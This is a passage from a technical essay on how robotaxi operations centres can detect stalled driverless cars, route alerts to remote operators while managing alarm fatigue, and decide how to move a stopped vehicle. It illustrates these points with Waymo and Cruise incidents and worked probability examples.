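This method fails if the stated cause keeps changing. For example, the perception software might label the same object "vehicle" for five seconds, then "unknown object" for five seconds, and so on. If each change starts a new timer, no timer ever runs out. A second timer that runs regardless of the stated cause would fix this.

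The exemption for traffic signals creates another gap. Wilson (2026) reports in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* that in May 2026 a driver filmed herself stuck between two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light. She said she had been there for 50 minutes and through about ten green lights. Her figures are estimates, and nobody has explained why the cars stood there or whether they had requested help. A red light is a valid reason to stand still only until it turns green. Herbach and Fairfield anticipated this problem and added that a car might classify itself as stuck after standing too long at a signal.

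A car can also have a valid reason to wait that never goes away, as when two cars wait for each other. On a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, several Waymo cars stood in gridlock until someone who appeared to be a technician got into one and moved it, according to InsideEVs. *A-DRIVE* (2022) describes how a car at a junction could detect such a deadlock. The car passes through states such as "approach", "wait" and "crossing", and while it is waiting or crossing, it uses its own sensors and the time it has waited to determine whether it is in a deadlock.

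Deadlocks within an operations centre's own fleet are easier to find. If each car reports which vehicle it is waiting for, a program can follow the chain from car to car. If the chain returns to its starting point, the cars are deadlocked, and the program does not need a timer to detect this. Database systems use the same method to find transactions that block each other.

### An expiry time for each reason

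A reason for stopping is more useful if it comes with an expiry time. After that, the car has to confirm the reason with new sensor data or stop relying on it. "Red light" could expire after one full signal cycle, and "pedestrian crossing" after half a minute.

Expiry times allow long waits without a long delay in detecting stalls. A car at a level crossing could confirm every minute that the barrier was still down, and so wait ten minutes for a freight train without a false alarm. If it could no longer detect the barrier, its reason for waiting would expire within a minute. The monitor still needs an upper limit for the whole wait, because a broken barrier can stay down.

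An operator's permission can also expire. *Techniques for Contacting a Teleoperator*, a Zoox patent application (Gogna, Goldman and Orecchio, 2020), describes an operator who tells a car to stop yielding to a certain object. The permission might last between five seconds and a minute, or until the car reaches a given place. If the object is a digger that moves back and forth within a work site, the operator can mark the area where it should remain. The car starts yielding again if the digger leaves that area.

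An operator's answer may also fail to get the car moving. In another patent, *Route Traversal Using Remote Vehicle Assistance*, a car sends a new request if it remains at a safe stopping place for a set time.

### What other traffic is doing

If vehicles in the next lane are moving, a stopped car probably isn't in a traffic jam. Gogna and colleagues use this as a second check, after the car has made no progress for a set time (they suggest from three seconds to three minutes). The car then looks for a traffic light and checks whether vehicles in other lanes have also stopped. If it finds neither explanation, it contacts an operator and reports what it is yielding to and for how long.

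The same reasoning can help a car judge the vehicle in front of it. *Detecting blocking objects* (Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp, 2021), another Zoox patent, distinguishes a blocking vehicle, such as a parked delivery truck, from one that has merely paused. A fixed rule can confuse the two if it counts a vehicle as blocking when it has not moved for a set time under a green light and is more than 15 m from the junction. The rule correctly flags a broken-down car, but it also flags the last car in a long queue. The robotaxi then changes lanes to pass that car and cannot get back in because the rest of the queue is in the way.

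In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless vehicles, a car called Caroline approached a traffic jam, apparently mistook the last vehicle for a fixed obstacle and tried to pass it, according to *Caroline* (2014). Caroline got stuck in a bank of earth, and people had to free it.

Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp replace the fixed rule with a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a blockage. Its inputs can include the distance to the junction, brake lights, open doors, people near the vehicle, and whether other vehicles are driving around it. *Determining the stationary state of detected vehicles* (2023) describes a simpler sign of a long stop, hazard lights without brake lights.

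Other traffic can be a bad guide when drivers break the law. Several vehicles passed the school bus in Austin while its stop arms were out, which made it look as if the Waymo car should move too, although the law required it to wait. Two stalled robotaxis side by side can cause the opposite error, because each car's software could mistake the other's standstill for a traffic jam.

Even without a jam, software may drive past one stopped vehicle and stop for another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 252 test runs in which Autoware, the open-source driving software, met a stopped vehicle that blocked part of its lane. It never hit the vehicle. In 84 runs it drove past without stopping, with clearances of 0.24 to 2.75 m. In the other 168 it stopped, nearly always more than 5.6 m away. The 84 runs came from 28 test layouts,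 each repeated three times with the same result, so whether the software stopped probably depended more on the layout than on chance. A company could use such tests to find the layouts in which its own cars are likely to stop.

### Asking for fresh evidence

The operations centre can also test a stopped car by asking it questions, such as which object it is waiting for, when its sensors last detected that object, and what would have to change before it could go. The answer should include a random number sent with the questions and rely only on sensor data recorded after the questions arrived. As with the question-answer watchdog, this prevents the car from passing the test with old data.

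Such a test would expose a planner that was still working from a list of objects several minutes old, but not a persistent error, because software that mistook a road marking for a car a minute ago will probably do so again when given a new image. A different sensor offers a more independent check. A painted line has no height, for example, so it should not appear as an object in a laser scan. If the sensor results conflict, a person can look.

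The operator also needs to know what happened earlier. Dolgov and Herbach (2021) patented a "rewind mode" for Waymo that gives the operator information about the car when, for example, it has been stopped for a certain time.

### From evidence to a probability

No single check settles the matter, so the monitor has to work with probabilities. Suppose that 1% of stops are stalls, that a stalled car never moves off by itself, and that ordinary stops last 20 seconds on average, with an exponential distribution. The chance that an ordinary stop lasts longer than *t* seconds is then e^(−t/20). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a car is stalled if it has not moved for *t* seconds is

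P(stalled) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−t/20)).

At first the probability is just 1%. It rises as ordinary stops come to an end and stalls do not.

The exponential distribution makes very long ordinary stops unrealistically rare. Suppose instead that 5% of ordinary stops are long queues that average 120 seconds, while the other 95% still average 20 seconds. The term e^(−t/20) then becomes 0.95 × e^(−t/20) + 0.05 × e^(−t/120).

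| Time stopped | P(stalled), short stops only | P(stalled), with some long queues |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 s | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 120 s | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 180 s | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 300 s | over 0.99 | 0.71 |

In the first model, the probability that the vehicle has stalled reaches 0.80 after two minutes. In the second, which includes a small share of long queues, it takes about six minutes.

Evidence about the surroundings can provide the same certainty much sooner. Suppose the car has stood for 120 seconds and vehicles in the next lane are driving past freely. If such traffic is eight times as likely during a stall as during an ordinary stop, the odds of a stall rise from about 0.49 to 3.9, and the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.80, the same increase that four more minutes of waiting would give.

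All these figures are invented, because the companies have not published the real proportion of stalls. A Nissan and Renault patent, *Teleoperation for exception handling* (Pedersen, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2021), gives one older figure: a car needed an operator 19 times in a three-hour drive around San Francisco. Each case took about a minute, so the operator was busy for 11% of the driving time. The patent does not report how often the car stopped altogether, and one drive with an early system is a poor guide to current fleets.

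A company can replace the exponential curve with its own records of how long cars stop at each place and time of day. At a traffic light, for example, many stops end when the signal changes, so the chance that a car has stalled should jump if it is still there after a green light.

### When to raise an alert

How high the probability has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability of a stall, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed stall. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is wasted if the car is not stalled. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives the rule

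alert when p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In the model without long queues, the probability reaches 0.1 after 20 × ln 11, or about 48 seconds. Including long queues delays the alert only to about 55 seconds. The queues matter much more when a needless response is worse than a miss. If sending a crew for nothing is four times as bad as failing to send one when it is needed, the threshold is 0.8, and the queues increase the wait from two minutes to six.

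A threshold of 0.1 produces many false alarms. In the model without long queues, 100 of every 10,000 stops are stalls and 900 are ordinary stops that last longer than 48 seconds, so nine in ten alerts are false. That is acceptable if an operator can dismiss each false alarm at a glance, but not if each takes a minute. The monitor can reduce the number of false alarms by requesting new evidence from the car before alerting the operator, which requires almost no resources.

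The rule assumes a missed stall is never reported, but in practice the monitor can wait and check again. In the model without long queues, the same formula gives the best time to alert if *M* is the harm from leaving a stall unreported for another 20 seconds, the average length of an ordinary stop. Suppose a false alarm takes up 30 seconds of an operator's time, a stalled car holds up five drivers, and everyone's time counts equally. Another 20 seconds of delay then wastes 100 driver-seconds. The threshold is 30/130, or 0.23, and the alert goes out after about 68 seconds.

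Pedersen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a stopped vehicle in the car's path. Their software weighs how likely the vehicle is to have stopped for good against the consequences of overtaking it. If the risk is low enough, the car overtakes by itself. Otherwise, the software sends a request to an operator, and withdraws it if the obstruction clears first.

Detection errors may lean towards too many alerts. According to *Managing Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles in Certain Situations* (2023), a patent application, machine-learning models that detect stuck cars can be overly conservative. A person may then have to clear the "stuck" label before the car can continue, even if it was never stuck. The application says that getting a car moving through an operator can take a minute or more, and proposes that cars leaving a parking place handle some cases by themselves. Such a car would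 count as stuck if an object unlikely to move, such as a parked vehicle, blocked its path.

Companies also have a financial reason to reduce the number of requests. Koopman (2026), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that measuring how often cars request help works against safety if staff are under pressure to lower that number. In the alert rule, this pressure increases *F* for reasons unrelated to the road, so cars wait longer before sending a request.

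The software needs far stronger evidence to end a lawful wait than to ask a person about it, because a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a question but can be dangerous if the car acts on it. Cars acting on false alarms led to Waymo's school bus recall. The cars had correctly stopped or begun to stop for school buses. The software then sometimes classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release of August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

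### How the location changes the threshold

The harm from a missed stall depends on where the car has stopped. The following table uses invented cost ratios and the model without long queues.

| Location | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Time until alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kerb of a quiet street | 1 | 0.5 | 92 s |
| Lane of a side street | 9 | 0.1 | 48 s |
| Busy traffic lane | 30 | 0.03 | 24 s |
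| Railway crossing | 1,000 | 0.001 | Immediately |

On the railway crossing, the threshold is lower than the 1% chance of a stall at the start of any stop, so the monitor should send an alert as soon as the car stops. Immediate alerts make sense in this model whenever a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But even an immediate alert may be too slow if a train is coming, so the car should not drive onto the tracks until there is room for it on the other side.

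Where a car stops also affects how likely it is to have stalled. A car has many good reasons to stop in front of a closed railway barrier, but hardly any to stop on the tracks. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) flags a stop as invalid if a simulated car in the middle of an intersection moves at 5 mph or less for at least two seconds. This strict rule works because the simulation contains no pedestrians or oncoming vehicles to wait for. On a real road, a car waiting to turn left would often break it.

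Previous stalls at the same place are also evidence that a stopped car has stalled. If one stop in 20 at a junction is a stall, instead of one in 100, the alert time for a cost ratio of nine falls from 48 seconds to 15. After a few cars had gotten stuck on the right turn in Culver City, a monitor could have used a shorter alert time there.

### Slow vehicles

A fixed deadline works badly for slow vehicles because their normal rate of progress varies widely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* extends the freezing robot problem to vehicles that creep forward too cautiously. It cites one study in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55. A monitor that detected only complete stops would miss the decline in performance at lower densities.

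One solution is to compare a car's progress with what is normal for that place and time. If cars usually cover a distance *D* in a certain period, with a standard deviation *s*, and this car has covered *d*, its shortfall is

z = (D − d) / s.

Suppose a robotaxi has covered 40 m in the last five minutes. Outside a stadium after a match, cars might cover 60 m on average in that time, with a standard deviation of 20 m. The robotaxi is one standard deviation below average, so it is slow but normal for the conditions. On an ordinary street, where cars average 1,500 m with a standard deviation of 300 m, the same 40 m is almost five standard deviations below average, so the robotaxi needs attention even though it is still moving.

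Travel times rarely follow a normal distribution, so a monitor should rank the car's travel time against those of past trips instead of converting *z* directly into a probability. It should also measure progress over a long enough period, since cars in city traffic often stand still for a minute but rarely go ten minutes without making progress.

When a monitor compares a vehicle's speed with that of surrounding traffic, it should include vehicles driven by people. If all the robotaxis in an area have stopped, as many did in the San Francisco blackout, each looks normal beside the others. Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp suggest judging another vehicle by a relative threshold, such as less than 20% of the average speed of traffic, and a monitor could apply the same test to its own car.

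Queues at traffic lights allow a more precise comparison. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* assumes that a queue moves at at least 0.5 metres per second while the light is green, or one vehicle length of 7 m every 14 seconds. A car 28 m from the line should therefore reach it within 56 seconds of green. Time spent at a red light is not included. The researchers investigated cars that took longer and found that simulated cars often slowed down for a queue, then failed to start quickly enough when it moved off.

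### Five cases

The table below applies these checks to five situations. The first two are usually ordinary waits, and the other three need attention from outside the car.

| Situation | Progress and other traffic | Reason and expiry | Response to a request for fresh data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | No progress; vehicles beside the car also stand | Red signal; expires after one cycle | New image shows a red light | Wait, but alert if the car stays put on green with a clear road |
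| Queue | Progress in short steps; nearby lanes are slow too | Vehicle ahead; renewed each time the queue moves | Vehicle ahead has its brake lights on | Wait, and compare the rate of progress with normal traffic |
| Double-parked van | No progress; others drive around | Vehicle ahead; expires soon after others pass | Van has its hazard lights on and a door open | Ask an operator for a way around |
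| Frozen planner | No progress, although the road is clear or others pass | No reason, or one that keeps changing | Sensors disagree, or the car finds no safe path | Alert an operator |
| Lost link | Unknown | Last reported reason, until it expires | No answer | Treat as unknown; alert when the silence is unusual for the place |

The van is the hardest to judge because it looks like the last vehicle in a queue until other evidence arrives. After 60 seconds, the model with long queues gives a probability of 0.12 that the robotaxi will need help. If traffic is passing freely, which is again assumed to be eight times as likely in a stall, the probability rises to 0.51. Hazard lights, assumed to be five times as likely in a stall, would raise it to 0.84. But this calculation treats the two clues as independent, and drivers may be going around the van because they have seen its hazard lights.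 The true figure is probably between 0.51 and 0.84, far above the threshold for asking an operator.

When the link to a car is lost, the operations centre cannot use most of these checks. It knows only the car's last position, its last stated reason and how long it has been silent. A phi accrual detector can convert the length of the silence into a level of suspicion. The centre can give a car last seen entering a tunnel a few minutes to reappear, but not one last seen on a railway crossing. If another robotaxi is due to pass the spot, its cameras can show whether the silent car is still there.

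## Getting an alert to someone who acts on it

When the estimated probability of a stall passes the alert threshold, the monitor sends an alert. The alert helps only if it reaches someone who has the time and tools to deal with the car and who still takes alerts seriously after a shift full of false ones.

### The path of an alert

The software first gives the alert a priority. A car on a railway crossing goes ahead of one at the kerb, and a car with a passenger usually goes ahead of an empty one in the same spot. In the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe, a fleet manager ranks the requests and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who handles one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that these jobs should be separate because understanding one car's situation takes so much attention that the same person cannot also oversee the fleet. If remote help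 fails, a field operator goes to the car.

Each alert should go to one named person, because people in a group tend to leave a problem to each other. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. A company can still pool its agents to keep waits short, as long as the software picks one free agent for each alert.

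The sequence below, with invented times, would suit an occupied car in the lane of a side street.

| Time | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Monitor detects a probable stall | Alert goes to agent A |
| 20 seconds later | A has not accepted it | Alert moves to agent B and appears on the supervisor's screen |
| On acceptance | A or B opens the car's video | A progress timer starts |
| 2 minutes after acceptance | Car has made no progress | Alert sounds again for the agent and the supervisor |
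| 5 minutes after acceptance | Still no progress | Dispatcher sends a field crew |

Passing an alert from one agent to another achieves little if the whole pool is overloaded, so the supervisor needs the authority to take an agent off less urgent work. The timers should run on a server, since a timer on an agent's workstation would stop if the workstation crashed.

### Why accepting an alert must not end it

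Chemical plants have long used alarm panels designed to keep operators from forgetting an alert. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes a typical one. A new alarm flashes a light and sounds a buzzer. When the operator acknowledges it, the buzzer stops and the light stays on steadily until the temperature or pressure returns to normal.

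A stalled car is back to normal when it is making progress along its route or, if the trip is over, is parked somewhere safe. Speed alone is a poor test, because if the car lurched forward 2 m and stopped again, its alert would close and a new one would open a minute later with its timers reset. Engineers call an alarm that keeps switching on and off a *chattering alarm*, and they use delays and margins to suppress it. For example, a monitor could close an alert only after the car has advanced 100 m along its route.

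Operators sometimes have a good reason to silence an alert, such as when a car has to wait for a tow truck. Industrial plants allow this through *shelving*, which hides an alarm for a limited time. The alarm then comes back automatically, so nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

### Alerts from the police and fire service

Alerts from people in the street can also fail to reach someone who acts on them. When Austin expects many emergency crews at a scene, it emails the robotaxi companies to ask them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. An ordinary email has no acknowledgement timer, and its sender cannot tell whether anyone has acted on it.

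The city relied on this system after a mass shooting on West Sixth Street on 1 March 2026. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. The Austin Chronicle reported that about eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped across the path of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Soon afterwards, four or five Waymo cars were lined up at a junction with ambulances stuck behind them. Police and firefighters tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance.

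Council member Paige Ellis said about half an hour passed between the city's notice and the start of the exclusion zone, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. An emergency medical services commander added that the zone was much smaller than the city had expected. The head of the service did not believe the blocked ambulance had affected any patient. Waymo gave the city a confidential account of the night, so the public does not know where the notice was delayed or whether the cars had already requested help. The company has since changed its rules for exclusion zones and says they now match or exceed the city's request.

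Phone calls are quicker when someone answers. Officers got through to Waymo quickly that night but had waited up to three minutes on other occasions, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. During the San Francisco blackout, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A company could apply the same timers to these calls and emails as it does to alerts from its cars, so that an unanswered one moves to another person.

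### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false or unimportant alarms begin to answer them late or not at all, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most participants responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true. This is a sensible way to save effort when missing an alarm does little harm, but it is disastrous when one alarm in 30 is true and missing it could kill someone.

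Problems with alarms are best documented in hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent messages on a screen. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which were fatal. Alarm fatigue was one cause of these events, and others included inaudible alarms and wrong settings.

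Operators can also miss a true alarm when too many sound at once. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

### How many alarms are too many

Industrial plants have agreed limits on alarms. The main sources are the American standard ISA-18.2 and publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), *Alarm Systems*, whose fourth edition was published in 2024. The figures below are from the IChemE Safety Centre, which drew on the third edition, and apply to one operator's console.

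| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm *flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The guide also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half of all alarms have high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide which to handle first.

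The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. That is 144 alarms a day, while many chemical plants produce thousands, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. People can sometimes handle ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and if the alarms are simple.

These limits do not transfer directly to remote assistance. In the earlier staffing example, 70 agents received 100 requests a minute, or about 14 each in ten minutes. The refinery definition would class this as a permanent flood, but each request was a 30-second question that the agents were employed to answer. The limits are a better guide for stall alerts, which require an agent to find out what is wrong and then check that the car has moved. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures.

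### When nearly every alert is false

A detector can be right about the great majority of stops and still produce mostly false alerts, because stalls are rare. Suppose that one stop in 1,000 is a stall, and that the monitor detects 95% of stalls but also flags 3% of ordinary stops. In 100,000 stops there are 100 stalls, of which it flags 95. It also flags 3% of the other 99,900, or 2,997. The share of true alerts is

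95 / (95 + 2,997) ≈ 3.1%,

or about one in 33.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than making the monitor more sensitive. Detecting every stall would raise the share of alerts that are true only to 3.2%, while flagging 0.3% of ordinary stops instead of 3% would raise it to 24%.

An automatic second check, such as the request for fresh sensor data, can have a similar effect. If it removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 150 false and 90 true alerts remain, so 38% are true, but the system now misses ten stalls in 100 instead of five. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same cameras.

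The second check also reduces agents' workload. If 3,000 cars each stop 20 times an hour, they make 10,000 stops in ten minutes. The monitor alone would send 309 alerts in that time, or 4.4 for each of 70 agents, more than twice the rate considered poor in a refinery. The second check would cut this to 24 alerts, or about one per agent every half hour.

### Checking that someone is paying attention

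Railways have long used the *dead man's control*, a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. The train brakes if the driver lets go. This works if the driver falls away from the controls, but a weight resting on the control can also hold it in position. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls, and the inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down. The train left the track on a curve, and seven people died.

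A *vigilance device* instead turns on a light or buzzer when the driver has not touched a control for about a minute, and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Drivers can learn to press the button by habit. This can also happen with Britain's Automatic Warning System, which sounds the same horn for caution and stop signals. A driver who cancels dozens of caution warnings on a busy line may cancel the warning for a red signal in the same way.

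A better test for remote operators would require them to look at the screen. For example, the workstation could prompt them to select which lane a car is in. If an operator does not respond, the software should pass their alerts to a colleague, and stop a car only if that operator is driving it.

Other devices monitor activity or gaze. Activity is easy to fake. In 2021, Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on a Tesla's steering wheel, and the car drove around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. Gaze, which cameras can track, is harder to fake, but a person can look at a hazard and still not act. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 28% of the participants crashed into it even though they were watching the road, many because they expected the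 car to avoid it.

Planted test alerts check whether agents act on an alert rather than whether they look attentive. They may also improve performance, because people find more of what they see often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Frequent tests could therefore keep agents from expecting every stopped car to drive off by itself.

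Agents can defeat planted alerts if they learn to recognise them, for instance because the test car always has the same number. Mistaking a real stall for a test is worse. The software should therefore reveal a test only after the agent has dealt with it, and withdraw it as soon as a real alert needs that agent. An agent who passes 20 tests in a row could still miss up to about 14% of alerts (at 95% confidence), so a company learns more from the combined results of all its agents than from individual scores.

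The evidence for these devices comes mainly from trains, cars and laboratories rather than from remote operations centres.

### Sight, sound and touch

Remote operators notice a visual alert only if they are looking at the right part of the screen, and they are already busy watching video. Sound works wherever the operator is looking, but in a shared room it also interrupts colleagues, who may learn to ignore it. A vibrating seat or vest alerts only the person using it.

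Wang and colleagues summarise research on these differences, most of it with drivers who had to take over from automation. In one comparison of seven combinations, warnings that used sight, sound and touch together worked best. One meta-analysis found that adding touch helped most when workload was high, and another found that vibration worked better than visual warnings when the main task was visually demanding. Seat vibrations made drivers react faster, but in some tests they also made steering less steady. Two-stage warnings gave drivers better awareness and less stress than a single warning.

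A remote assistant cannot jerk the steering wheel and usually has more than a second or two to respond, so the gain in speed matters less than it does for a driver. Two-stage warnings could still be useful. The map could silently mark a car as doubtful, and the workstation could add sound or vibration once the evidence was stronger. Most false alerts would then be silent, a benefit that the reaction-time tests do not measure.

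### Riders who fall asleep

Remote staff also have to judge why a passenger isn't responding. In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. When firefighters opened the door, his trip had been over for nearly an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

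The assistants can see and speak to riders using cabin cameras and audio, but cannot shake a rider by the shoulder as a taxi driver would. If a rider does not answer, company rules often require an emergency call. When the assistant cannot tell whether the rider is breathing, dispatchers in Austin treat the case as a possible heart attack.

Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% ended with a trip to hospital. Officials in Austin said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, though San Francisco has not released its own figures. Nobody has published how much a call costs. The main drawback is that a crew is unavailable for other patients, and Roger Patterson of the Austin area's emergency medical services called the incidents "very resource-heavy".

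The calls can be justified even though 97% of them are false alarms. Under the alert rule, a 3% chance that a person is in danger justifies a call if failing to help someone in danger is more than 32 times as bad as sending a fire crew to wake a sleeper. For a possible heart attack, it surely is. But the company decides whether to call, while the city bears most of the burden. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued that a company has less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

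Kasendar's case also shows that a procedure can be both wasteful and slow. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls with every minute without treatment, so help that arrives after an hour would almost certainly be too late. The newspaper does not break down the hour, which may include time before the assistant noticed him. A better procedure would start as soon as the trip ended and take a minute or two. It would turn on bright cabin lights, play a loud sound and call the rider's phone before calling emergency services.

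Better evidence of a rider's condition could reduce the burden on the city without delaying help for riders who need it. In December 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco detected "unusual activity" in the cabin, and the assistant who checked on the rider called emergency services because she was giving birth. For sleeping riders, the most useful addition would be a sensor or a camera view clear enough to show breathing, because Austin's dispatchers base their response on whether the rider is breathing.

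## Moving or recovering a stopped vehicle

An operator who confirms a stall has to decide whether and how to move the car. Moving it or leaving it in place can injure someone. In 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software tried to clear the lane after a crash. In 2025, another sat stopped on a California freeway until a police officer drove it away.

### The order of choices

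The operator first needs the last few minutes of video, sound and vehicle data, which may show a bump, or a person who walked up to the car and never reappeared. The recording must run to the present, because a clip that ends at a crash leaves out anything the car did afterwards.

Next, the operator should check around and under the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that no vehicle should move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian or cyclist is known for certain, including anyone who might be underneath. The car's body hides part of this area from its sensors, so the operator may have to ask a passenger or passer-by to look. If anyone may be hurt, the operator should call the emergency services immediately.

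The operator also has to locate the riders, because one who has just stepped out may be standing beside a wheel. Waymo tells riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seat belts on, but lets them leave if they think it best.

The operator can then consider four options, in this order:

1. **Leave the car where it is.** This is right if someone may be under it or if a crash has damaged its sensors. It is also reasonable if the car is in nobody's way and the obstacle will soon clear.
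2. **Guide it a short way.** The operator suggests a path to the kerb and the ADS drives. This comes before remote driving because the car can still brake for something the operator has missed.
3. **Drive it remotely.** This can help when the software finds no path, but it relies on a good connection and a delayed picture, so the car should go no faster than walking pace.
4. **Send a person.** This is the slowest option, but a person on the spot can look under the car and can deal with a flat battery or a broken wheel.

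A company can send a crew to a stopped vehicle while an operator is still trying to move it remotely. Suppose the remote attempts take five minutes and work four times in five. If the company sends a crew at once, four journeys in five will be unnecessary, but when the remote attempts fail, the crew will clear the road five minutes sooner. That is probably worth the extra journeys on a freeway but not at a quiet kerb. On a railway crossing, the operator should use whatever gets the car off the tracks fastest.

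A rough calculation shows when moving is the safer choice. Let *q* be the chance that someone is under or against the car, *r* the chance per minute that another vehicle hits it, and *T* the number of minutes until help arrives. If both accidents would be equally bad, the car should move when

q < r × T.

Suppose help is 30 minutes away. If the risk of staying in a freeway lane is 1 in 2,000 per minute, the car should move unless *q* is above 1.5%. On a quiet street, where the risk is 1 in a million per minute, the limit is 0.003%. These figures are invented, but after a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of them, *q* could easily be 10% or more, which rules out moving in both places. Looking under the car can bring *q* close to zero in seconds, so it should come first even on a freeway. If the car is blocking an ambulance, the harm from the delay also favours moving.

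### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian at a junction in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with the state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman combined them into a single timeline.

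| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 s | Impact at 18.6 mph; the software records a collision from the side |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops about 20 feet further on |

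The car reached 7.7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian. Exponent identified the root cause as the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, because a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for a better place. One side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

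According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks software should likewise wait briefly for remote help after a collision, regardless of public pressure to clear the road. That pressure was considerable in 2023. In August, City & County of San Francisco officials warned in their slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that interference from driverless cars would strain fire and medical crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged the design that moved the car so quickly.

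A month after the crash, which Cruise's chief executive had reportedly called an extremely rare "edge case", the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. It also estimates that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would cover 10 million miles in two and a half weeks. Cruise's estimate doesn't apply to Waymo, which uses different software, but the mileage shows that a large fleet will meet rare situations regularly.

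### What the remote staff could have done

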